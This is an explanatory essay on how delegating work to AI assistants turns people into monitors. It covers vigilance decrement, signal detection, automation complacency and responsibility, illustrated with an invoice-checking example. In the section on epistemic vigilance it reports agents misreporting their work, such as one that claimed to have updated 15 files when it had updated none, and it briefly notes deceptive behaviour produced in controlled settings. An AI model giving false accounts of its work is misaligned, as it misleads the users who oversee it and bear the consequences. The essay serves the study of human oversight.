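# Delegation to AI assistants, sustained attention and the responsibility to stay vigilant

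## What delegation to an AI assistant leaves for the person to do

An AI assistant is a software system that carries out tasks for a user in response to requests in ordinary language. It sorts mail, drafts replies, writes code or pays bills, and when it takes several steps by itself people call it an agent. Delegation means giving such an assistant a task to carry out while remaining answerable for the result. The practice is spreading. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. A person who delegates stops doing the work and starts overseeing it. Psychologists have studied that kind of job since the Second World War, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about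 how much blame someone deserves for missing an error while supposedly watching.

This hypothetical example is used throughout. An office worker used to enter supplier invoices by hand and now has an AI assistant do it. The assistant processes 200 invoices a week and gets 2 of them wrong, for example by entering the wrong amount or paying the wrong account. Each wrong invoice that goes through costs the firm $400. Checking an invoice takes the worker 3 minutes, which costs $2 at $40 an hour.

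Checking every invoice takes ten hours a week and costs $400, while leaving them all unchecked costs $800 in errors, so the firm should want every invoice checked, provided that the checks work. Let *d* be the share of wrong invoices that the worker catches. The expected loss on an average invoice is $4 (1% of $400) and a check costs $2, so the net value of a check is 4*d* − 2 dollars, which breaks even when *d* is one half. A worker who catches nine errors in ten saves the firm $320 a week after the cost of the time, but one who catches four in ten leaves it $80 a week worse off than if nobody had checked. Whether checking is worthwhile therefore depends on how well the worker stays alert through ten hours of reading, with an average of one error every five hours.

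### What passes to the assistant and what stays

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described supervising autopilots and industrial robots as five stages: plan the task, teach the machine, monitor it, intervene, and learn for next time. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked whether that description still fits people who supervise AI coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with their usual agents for about 40 minutes, then had each one draw a diagram of how they supervised. The resulting description has seven stages. Planning absorbs most of the teaching, because a plan in plain language also serves as the instruction. Reviewing the finished work becomes a separate stage from monitoring. Developers make corrections by instructing the agent again or by editing the work themselves. Learning becomes updating the files of standing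 instructions that the agent reads next time. The developers also insisted on distinguishing monitoring from waiting, which has no counterpart in Sheridan's scheme. While the agent runs, the person does other work or, as one participant admitted, watches YouTube.

The invoice worker's week follows the same pattern. The worker writes down which suppliers to pay, how large a price difference to tolerate and when to stop and ask. The assistant reads the invoices, matches them, enters them and schedules the payments. Meanwhile, the worker watches or, more likely, does something else. The worker then reviews the batch, sends some items back, fixes a few by hand and perhaps adds a note about the supplier who bills in euros.

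It is harder to know how the effort divides among these stages. Park and colleagues also read Reddit threads in which developers discussed supervision, and they marked 1,114 relevant passages in an initial sample of 30 threads. Of these, 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring, about as many as concerned waiting. These counts measure what people post about, in threads chosen because they were rich in such talk, so they are weak evidence of how developers spend their time. They do suggest that the person's attention now falls mostly on finished work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) offers similar evidence from outside software. The 319 knowledge workers it surveyed reported that their effort was shifting toward verifying information, fitting the output into their work and looking after the task as a whole.

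Mittal and colleagues point out that a user who gives an AI assistant a short instruction hands over discretion about how to carry out the task, as well as its execution. For example, "Process this week's invoices" does not specify what to do with an invoice that lacks an order number. The assistant will decide how to handle it, and the worker may never learn that there was a decision to make.

People who delegate a task also lose the familiarity they gained by doing it, which is easy to overlook because nobody ever listed it as a duty. A clerk who types in 200 invoices also reads them, and learns that one supplier always rounds up and that another changed banks in March. Once an assistant does the typing, gaining that familiarity becomes a separate task. Some of the developers in the threads that Park and colleagues read took this on deliberately, following the agent's code as it appeared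 or still writing the difficult parts themselves so that they would continue to understand the system. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a guide to ways of working with AI, identifies disengagement from the output as the drawback of delegation, and advises people to verify selectively and to take the work back when it disappoints.

The worker remains fully answerable for delegated work. As Mittal and colleagues put it, the user defines the task, grants the authority and bears the consequences. They also identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts and had 73 experienced users of agents each rate a selection. The failures that participants considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These ratings are impressions, and nobody measured whether participants would actually have missed the failures. Still, such data probably understate the problem, because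 users cannot draw on failures they never noticed.

### Neither a tool nor a colleague

Relying on an AI assistant differs from relying on a tool or on another person. A spreadsheet formula is a tool whose procedure a person has fixed. It multiplies what is in the cells the same way every time, and if the total is wrong, someone typed a wrong number or wrote a wrong formula. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reserves the word delegation for tasks more complex than a simple subroutine could handle, and ties it to a transfer of authority. A rough test for the invoice case is whether the worker has left open how the job gets done. The worker does this with the assistant but not with the formula, and does it deliberately, since specifying every step would take as long as doing the work.

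A human colleague also has discretion, but Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that delegation between people relies on shared norms and mutual understanding that an AI agent does not reliably offer. A subordinate has absorbed the habits of the profession and the unwritten rules of the office. A manager can also ask whether the subordinate sees why something matters, and use the answer to correct their understanding. An assistant will answer that question too, often very well, but the exchange may not change how it handles the next case. Baum and colleagues conclude that the principal (the person on whose behalf the agent acts) has to spell out beforehand what a human colleague would have picked up. Standing instruction files of the kind Park and colleagues describe can partly substitute for that shared background, but somebody has to think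 of each rule first.

A worker who delegates to an AI assistant also has no one in the office to share the blame with. If a colleague pays the wrong account, the colleague can apologise, lose a bonus, and take some of the fault off the worker who handed over the task. Tomašev and colleagues include the transfer of responsibility and accountability in their definition of delegation, which makes sense between people or firms but not for the invoice assistant, which has no salary to dock and no reputation to lose. The firm that sells the assistant might bear some of the loss, depending on contract and law, but within the office the worker takes the blame alone. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) uses Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for this position, in which responsibility falls on end users just when others present the system as autonomous or intelligent. It also cites research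 by Cai and Mattingly suggesting that people who delegate judgment to a machine can feel less personally responsible, even where the machine only advises. If both points hold, the invoice worker carries more of the blame than someone with a human assistant would, but feels less responsible.

### Attention, and three things called vigilance

Checking invoices takes at least three kinds of attention. *The Making and Evaluation of Digital Games Used for the Assessment of Attention*, a systematic review, gives the usual definitions. Selective attention is attending to what is relevant and ignoring the rest, as when a clerk picks the account number out of a page of logos and line items. Divided attention is attending to several things at once, such as the invoice and a ringing phone. John Stuart Mill remarked in the nineteenth century, according to *Mill and Mental Phenomena*, that "attention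 is weakened by being divided". Sustained attention is staying focused for a continuous stretch, so that invoice 160 gets the same reading as invoice 4. Delegation strains all three, but sustained attention most directly, because the assistant removes the typing that used to keep the clerk's mind on the page. It also encourages clerks to divide their attention, since the point of handing over the work is to be free for something else.

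Three literatures use "vigilance" for three different capacities, and an argument that switches between them will go wrong.

In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. They criticize researchers for often using the word interchangeably with sustained attention, and propose separating the two by intensity. Driving on a long, straight highway with little traffic calls for vigilance, while driving in a city at rush hour calls for sustained attention. Checking invoices has features of both, since every page takes active reading but errors are rare. That rarity matters more for questions about delegation, so "vigilance" without a qualifier here means detecting rare signals.

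Some philosophers use "vigilance" for a form of self-control. *Vigilance and Control* (Murray and Vargas, 2020) describes it as a capacity to become aware, when acting, of considerations that bear morally or practically on what to do. Suppose the worker promised the warehouse on Monday to hold back one supplier's payment until a missing pallet arrives. On Thursday the batch comes up, the supplier's invoice has the right figures, and the worker approves it. There was no signal to detect, but the worker knew about the promise and didn't remember it in time. A note stuck to the screen might have prevented this.

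Epistemic vigilance is wariness toward a source of claims. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have a suite of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They stress that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but compatible with trust. They compare it to a crowded street, where people walk among strangers without hesitation partly because everybody is loosely watching where the others are going. In the invoice office, this vigilance matters when the assistant reports that it has matched all 200 invoices against the purchase orders. A worker can scan the totals carefully and still accept that report without question, even though it may be false. In the posts that Mittal and colleagues classified, about a tenth of the failures that users described were agents misreporting what they had done. One agent claimed to have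 updated 15 files when it had updated none.

Sperber and colleagues thought the main danger in communication lay in other people's interests and honesty, since others are on average mistaken no more often than we are. With an AI assistant, the emphasis shifts towards error. Tomašev and colleagues judge that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they note that researchers have produced deceptive behaviour in controlled settings. The invoice worker mostly faces a source that is usually right, sometimes wrong and equally fluent in both cases. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, describes two ways to fail with such a source. People can trust it too readily and adopt its errors, or check everything and repeat the work it was supposed to spare them. For the worker, the second failure would take ten hours a week. Kubsch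 adds that watching one's own reasoning, however closely, does not protect against a confident false claim from outside.

### The argument

With these distinctions in place, the worry about delegation and responsibility takes the form of an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Delegation turns doers into monitors. The developers in the study by Park and colleagues bear this out if "monitor" covers anyone whose remaining job is to find faults in work done elsewhere, whether during the run or after it. Taken narrowly, as watching the system while it works, the premise is doubtful, because many of them put their effort into the plan and then left the agent alone.

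2. People monitor reliable systems poorly. Baum and colleagues call monitoring the hardest of Sheridan's functions to perform well over time, and laboratory studies find that detection falls as a watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described continuing to prompt and approve without reasoning about the content. They also described checking less when the stakes were low or time was short, and that can be perfectly sensible. The premise needs people to check worse than the stakes call for. Checking less is not enough.

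3. Reliance may also weaken the ability itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, maintain that oversight "degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Theirs is a position paper that gathers other people's findings and reports no experiment of its own. The argument can survive without this premise, but the remedy changes. If only the habit of checking has lapsed, a prompt may bring it back, and if the skill has gone, a prompt will not.

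4. Blame and legal standards assume that people can attend. Murray and Vargas rely on the principle that someone is blameworthy for an outcome only if they could have avoided it. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me?*, finds a similar thought in the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who grounded responsibility for negligence in a person's capacity to do what the law requires. The law of negligence measures conduct against a "reasonable person" who takes ordinary care. The premise has opponents. Baum and colleagues defend what they call strict moral answerability, under which the principal owes others an account of what the agent did regardless of fault, because there was an earlier chance to take precautions.

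5. So either employers, courts and colleagues hold people to something they cannot do, or the duties must change.

Much of the argument depends on what "can" means in the fourth premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether blame requires awareness of one's wrongdoing or only the capacity to be aware of it, and a defender of the existing duties will naturally say the capacity is enough. With any wrong invoice that got through, the worker had the page on the screen, knew what a correct invoice looks like, and could have caught the error. That seems right and seems to justify the complaint.

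Over a year of 50 working weeks, the worker would face 100 wrong invoices. If the worker catches each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance of catching all of them is about one in 38,000. At 99%, which is better than anyone should expect from ten hours a week of reading, the chance is still only 37%. So although the worker could have caught any one of the errors, catching all of them was not realistic. If every miss counts as a fault, even a careful person is close to certain to commit faults. The two sides disagree about whether that is unjust or simply part of having a job with responsibility. Another possibility is that the blame belongs to an earlier decision. The worker may be at fault for accepting 200 invoices a week on these terms, or the employer for setting them, even if nobody could have stayed alert enough on the Thursday when the wrong payment went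 out.

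## Sustained attention and why it falls during monitoring

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. He studied their working conditions and reproduced them in a laboratory, where observers sat in a monotonous setting and watched a thin line move round like the hand of a clock. The line advanced in regular steps, and observers had to report its occasional double steps. Hemmerich and colleagues recount that detection dropped steeply in the first half hour of the two-hour watch, then more slowly.

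Mackworth also tested remedies for the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on the observers' performance reduced or removed it. Urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect, and a manager does much the same by telling the invoice worker to pay more attention after a wrong payment.

Today's tests are much shorter. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, digits flash up one after another and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, a counter starts at unpredictable moments and the participant stops it as fast as possible. Researchers record misses, mistaken presses, and slow or irregular responses. Group averages usually follow a curve like Mackworth's, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that the curve seldom fits any one person's record.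 An office therefore cannot use it to predict how many minutes its invoice worker can keep checking effectively.

### Failing to see an error and declining to report it

Detection can fall for more than one reason, and the detection rate alone cannot show which, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate*. Researchers try to separate the reasons by also counting false alarms, using signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to monitoring in the early 1960s.

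Suppose each invoice arouses some degree of suspicion in the worker. Wrong invoices arouse more on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because a correct invoice with a strange layout can look worse than a wrong one with a tidy layout. The worker queries everything above some cutoff. The hit rate is the share of wrong invoices that the worker queries, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Two quantities then describe the worker:

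Sensitivity: *d′* = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Criterion: *c* = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups, which reflects how well the worker can tell wrong invoices from correct ones. It is not the catch rate *d* in the earlier calculation. The criterion is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the groups. The higher the criterion, the worse an invoice has to look before the worker queries it.

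Suppose that in the first hour the worker catches 90% of wrong invoices and queries 5% of correct ones. Sensitivity is 2.93 and the criterion is 0.18. Hours later, the worker catches 70% of the wrong ones and queries 1% of the correct ones. Sensitivity has barely changed, at 2.85, but the criterion has risen to 0.90. The worker can still detect errors about as well as before but has become less willing to report them.

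This shift might benefit the firm. Over a week's batch of 200 invoices, the stricter cutoff lets through an extra 0.4 wrong invoices on average, which costs $160, but it spares the worker about eight needless queries. If each needless query costs more than about $20, the equivalent of half an hour of the worker's time, the firm saves money despite the lower detection rate.

Klein and Feltmate trace a dispute, dating from 1963, over whether sensitivity or the criterion usually changes during monitoring. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only a rising criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found falling sensitivity. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when items come quickly, about one every 2.5 seconds or faster, and the observer has to compare each with a standard held in memory. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues pooled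 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many that lacked one or both of these features.

Some of those losses may come from how sensitivity is calculated. Suppose a worker's hits fall from 90% to 70% while false alarms fall from 1% to 0.1%. True sensitivity stays at 3.61. But a test block with 75 harmless items would produce an average of 0.75 false alarms at first and 0.075 later, so the researcher will often count none in either block. Some researchers enter 1% when the count is zero, and doing so for both blocks makes sensitivity appear to drop from 3.61 to 2.85. Thomson and colleagues raised this objection to most modern vigilance tests, which are short and easy and so produce few false alarms.

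The worker may also have stopped reading for a while. Suppose the worker's skill and cutoff stay as they were in the first hour, but their mind wanders on one invoice in five and they approve it unread. Hits fall to 72% and false alarms to 4%. The formulas give a sensitivity of 2.33 and a criterion of 0.58, so the worker appears to have lost skill and adopted a stricter standard, though neither has happened.

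Researchers can identify such lapses by varying how obvious the targets are, since someone who misses even obvious ones probably wasn't looking. McCarley and Yamani (2021) tested 99 young adults this way in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* and found evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) found changes in criterion, lapses and guessing but none in sensitivity. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the decline to the criterion. Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss in every setting, which seems right because the newer methods have covered few kinds of task. Still, recent evidence mostly suggests that tired observers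 can see the signal when they look.

### Why attention leaves the task

Psychologists disagree about what causes the lapses and the reluctance. According to the oldest theory still in contention, monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental capacity, which only rest restores. If so, performance should decline faster on harder tasks, and many experiments have found that it does. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes experiments in which performance fell faster when people also had to hold locations or words in memory.

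Underload theorists believe nearly the reverse. They think monitoring is so dull that people drift into doing it mindlessly, and that a little more to do should help. Some experiments also support this view, finding better performance when a second task was added. A compromise view is that people perform best at a middling level of demand. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one experiment in which performance declined during both an easy and a demanding version but not during an intermediate one, though they add that this result does not always replicate.

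According to two newer accounts, people's attentional capacity stays constant, but they direct it elsewhere. On the resource-control account, the mind wanders by default, and people gradually lose the control that keeps it on the task. On the opportunity-cost account, people compare, mostly without noticing, the benefit of continuing with the benefit of turning their attention to something else. Rewards or interest should then make the decline less steep. If this second account is right, the invoice worker may find it especially hard to stay attentive, because other work is usually waiting.

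In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested a point on which the theories disagree. If performance falls because capacity runs out, telling people their scores might make them try harder overall, but their performance should still fall just as steeply. In a nine-minute task, 595 students watched characters appear for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. After every 90 characters there was a ten-second pause, when about half of the students saw their accuracy. Sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations from the first block to the last among students who saw no score, and hardly changed among those who did. Part of this difference came from a jump in sensitivity after the first score. From the second block on, both groups declined, but the students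 who saw their scores declined about half as much. A version twice as long, with 99 students, also produced a smaller decline with feedback.

Robison and colleagues' third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no effect of feedback, and performance declined similarly in all groups. In an unplanned analysis, they found that feedback helped mainly students with lower scores on reasoning tests, which they suggest explains the difference from the first two experiments. The laboratory was also different, so there may be other explanations. The first two experiments are evidence against depletion as the full explanation for the decline, but the third result is what a depletion theorist would expect.

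The evidence for mind wandering is more direct. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, had 310 students do a ten-minute version of the digit task online and interrupted them 15 times to ask how far their thoughts had strayed. Between the first third of the task and the last, accuracy fell by about 7% and mind-wandering ratings rose by 26%. Students whose mind wandering increased more tended to lose more accuracy (a correlation of −0.48). Those who reported more motivation and interest drifted less and kept steadier response times, but their accuracy did not fall significantly less. Students rated their motivation after the task, so those who had noticed their thoughts drifting might well have concluded that they weren't interested.

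No single theory explains all of this. Klein and Feltmate point out that jumping spiders also respond less as a task goes on, and that caffeine reduces this decline. A spider seems unlikely to be weighing up its other opportunities, so part of the effect may have a more basic cause, such as arousal or getting used to a stimulus. In *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial introducing a collection of recent studies, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that control, motivation, mind wandering and limits of the nervous system all contribute, in proportions that vary with the task.

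### Waiting for something to approve

Someone overseeing an AI agent often has nothing to do until a request comes up. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar job in aviation in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. The display showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position, all fluctuating slightly. The autopilot also made 154 larger changes, each affecting one of these values for three seconds. These changes were 8 to 92 seconds apart, with short gaps the most common. Participants had to judge whether each large change went in the same direction as the previous one, which counted as correct, or the opposite direction, which counted as an error.

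Participants responded more slowly the longer they had waited, but they did not slow down over the session. Accuracy was about 90% and did not credibly fall with longer waits or over the session. However, the analysis left out the trials on which participants gave no answer, about a tenth of the total, so missing a change altogether, the failure that matters most in oversight, did not lower the accuracy figure.

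Ficarella and colleagues also tracked the participants' eyes in the four seconds before each change. After long waits, people moved their eyes less often and rested them longer on each spot, which the researchers interpreted as disengagement. Late in the session, people blinked more often and for longer, which the researchers interpreted as falling alertness. A program trained to predict from the eye data whether a response would be fast or slow was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is far too weak to tell a supervisor when a particular person has stopped paying attention. The study had only twelve participants and used an artificial rule, so its evidence is limited, but it suggests that a worker's first response after a long quiet spell may be slow even early in the day.

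### Why rare errors slip through

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first showed this in visual search. When the researchers cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. The invoice assistant's error rate is also 1%. A worker who missed 30% of the wrong invoices would save the firm $160 a week after the cost of checking, half of what a worker who missed 10% would save.

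Trained people are also prone to the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners, and others in which drivers noticed road hazards less when hazards were rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that the real prevalence of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks is well below 1%.

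*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) includes among its explanations that people demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, that they stop searching too early, and that they start each case leaning towards "nothing there".

Demanding stronger evidence is partly what a rational checker would do. If *p* is the share of invoices that are wrong, the criterion that minimises the firm's losses in the standard model is

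*c* = ln[ ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a needless query / cost of a miss) ] / *d′*

When a needless query costs $20 and a miss costs $400, the best criterion for a worker with a sensitivity of 2.93 depends on how many invoices are wrong. If half are wrong, the best criterion is −1.02, and an ideal worker would query a third of the correct invoices and miss fewer than 1% of the wrong ones. If 1% are wrong, the best criterion is 0.55, and the ideal worker would miss 18% of them. If the assistant improved until only one invoice in a thousand was wrong, the ideal worker would miss 45%, and reading every invoice at $2 each would cost more than it saved. Some checkers who miss a larger share of errors as an assistant improves are therefore responding sensibly. Complacency is checking less than the error rate and the stakes call for.

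Giving up early and letting one's mind wander are harder to defend than adjusting one's standards. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets present on either 10% or 50% of trials, and its title states its conclusion. If that is right, adjusted standards explain only a small part of why people miss rare targets more often, and the same wandering attention that lowers detection over time also makes rare errors easy to miss.

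### From the clock to the invoice

Reading an assistant's output differs from watching Mackworth's clock. The psychologist Peter Hancock even argues that researchers cause the decrement themselves by imposing an artificial watch on people who would never have chosen it. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that people also get worse at detecting critical events in realistic automated driving and in military surveillance. But in both of those tasks people watch a scene that moves at its own speed, whereas the invoice worker can set the pace.

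Letting workers set their own pace should help a good deal. The double jump of the clock hand is over in a moment, while an invoice stays on the screen until the worker moves on. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people do better at vigilance tasks when they control the timing. Parasuraman's two conditions for losing sensitivity need not apply either, if the worker has the purchase order open next to the invoice instead of having to remember it. But the worker can also skim. At one minute each instead of three, 200 invoices take three hours and twenty minutes instead of ten hours, and nothing in the process prevents this. Self-pacing makes it easy to stop a search too early, which is one of the suspected causes of the prevalence effect.

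Real consequences may also help sustain attention. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall over time, and they suggest that the stakes are one reason. The type of judgment may matter too. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* analyses a monitoring task that relied more on thinking than on perception. Lapses also increased over time in that task, but the effects on people's responses were modest and partly cancelled out. The performance of an office worker reading invoices may therefore decline less than a radar operator's, though some lapses should still be expected.

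Participants in these experiments know what the target looks like, but an assistant's mistake can take a form the worker has never thought of. This difference may matter more than anything described above. For example, an assistant might direct a payment to a real supplier's old bank account while every figure on the page looks right. The worker could read that invoice with full attention and suspect nothing. In signal detection terms, the worker's sensitivity to that kind of error was low from the first minute, and breaks and feedback won't raise it unless the worker also learns what to look for.

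Air traffic control resembles office oversight more than the Mackworth clock test does, because controllers make varied judgments over long shifts and automation handles part of the routine. In *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) reviewed 34 studies of controllers' vigilance. They conclude that controllers perform worse when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much, and that task demands, time in position, time of day and the passivity induced by automation interact to affect performance. They also note that investigators can't use logs of what happened to the aircraft to reconstruct where a controller's attention was in the seconds before a near miss. Similarly, an invoice approval log shows when a worker approved a payment but not whether they had read the invoice.

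## Why people stop checking an assistant that is usually right

An alert worker with time to spare can still approve an invoice unread because the last few hundred were fine. Psychologists distinguish automation complacency, which is checking too little because the system usually works, from automation bias, which is accepting a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. If the assistant fails to flag a duplicate bill and the worker, relying on it to do so, never looks, that is complacency. If the assistant reports that an invoice matches its purchase order and the worker approves it without comparing the two, that is automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They studied how people cope when automation fails for the first time after repeatedly working correctly, and they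 link missing advice to complacency and wrong advice to automation bias.

Complacency differs from both trust and fatigue. Trust is an expectation that the system will get things right, and that expectation may be accurate. Someone who correctly believes that an assistant is right 99 times in 100 may still check every large payment. A tired worker reads badly late in the day and better after a night's sleep, but a complacent worker can skip checks even when rested.

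### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts with designers who consider the human operator unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator gets the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that usually comes down to monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

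Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. But skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be skilled at running the plant. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas an operator who has to respond quickly to a failure must act on very little information.

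Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge held that nobody can pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more serious difficulty is that owners install the computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, so the operator can't check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

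Most of this applies to the invoice office, but the deeper difficulty doesn't, because the worker can read an invoice and a purchase order and confirm in three minutes that they match. The half-hour limit also looks too strict for invoices, since the worker reads them at their own pace.

Later research supports the point about fading skill but puts more emphasis on thinking skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study in which airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. It also cites research in which unused cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones. That is bad news for office workers, whose oversight depends entirely on cognitive skills. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to her own profession, criticising specialists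 for treating variation in how people work as a liability when training, procedures and automation would rarely succeed without people who adapt. Bainbridge had similarly remarked that firms train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence.

### Attention that goes to other work

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), described an operator who, unlike Bainbridge's, has too much to do. They reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects, and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This describes the invoice worker well, since the firm bought the assistant to free up time, and other work soon fills that time.

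Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. On this view, a worker who approves an invoice that doesn't match the purchase order may have looked at the order without taking in the amount.

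Later work on AI agents supports the idea that attention moves elsewhere, and indicates that people partly choose to move it. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described deliberately leaving the evaluation to the AI in one situation and failing to notice that their oversight had lapsed in another. One of them called it "more of a discipline problem". Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal while supervising the system that pursues it, which is the situation in which complacency develops if Parasuraman and Manzey are right.

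### What a check is worth

Whether a worker checks too little depends on how much checking the job calls for, which we can work out for the invoice example. If a check catches 80% of errors and two invoices a week are wrong, checking all 200 costs $400 of the worker's time and catches 1.6 errors on average. That saves $640, so the firm gains $240 a week. If the vendor improves the assistant until it makes one error every two weeks, checking everything still costs $400 but saves only $160, so the firm loses $240 a week.

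In general, checking an invoice pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the invoice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the check. With *d* at 0.8, *L* at $400 and *c* at $2, the break-even error rate is 0.625%, or five wrong invoices every four weeks. Above that rate, a worker who doesn't check is complacent. Below it, a worker who stops checking is doing what the firm should want, provided that the numbers are right.

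A better assistant can therefore lead to more wrong payments. When the assistant makes two errors a week and the firm checks everything, 0.4 wrong invoices a week get through, compared with 0.5 when it makes half an error a week and the firm checks nothing. The firm still prefers the better assistant, because the total weekly cost of checking and uncaught errors falls from $560 to $200.

But a worker who stops checking gets worse at it. Someone who checks every invoice when there are two errors a week catches about 80 errors in a working year and learns what they look like. Someone who has stopped checking hears about errors only when a supplier complains. If after a year or two of this the worker would catch only 50% of errors, the break-even error rate rises to 1%, so even if the assistant went back to making two errors a week, checking would only just cover its cost. A worker who is out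 of practice therefore has less reason to check, and so gets even less practice. The 80% catch rate was probably too high for the improved assistant anyway, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

This leaves the firm exposed to unusual cases, such as a $60,000 invoice with a fraudster's bank details. According to slides hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The slides attribute people's poor response to failures to a loss of situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening in a process, what it means and what is likely to come next.

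### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, is the best-known test of whether better AI makes people work less hard. It opens with a model much like the invoice calculation. A recruiter sees an AI's signal about whether a candidate is good, and can either act on it or spend effort to find out for certain. The recruiter investigates only when the signal leaves enough doubt. A recruiter with a worthless signal always investigates and so is always right, while one with a perfect signal is right without investigating. Between these extremes the recruiter sometimes accepts a wrong signal, so the pair's accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves. To keep the mathematics simple, Dell'Acqua assumed that effort guarantees a correct answer. He expects a smaller dip if effort only improves accuracy.

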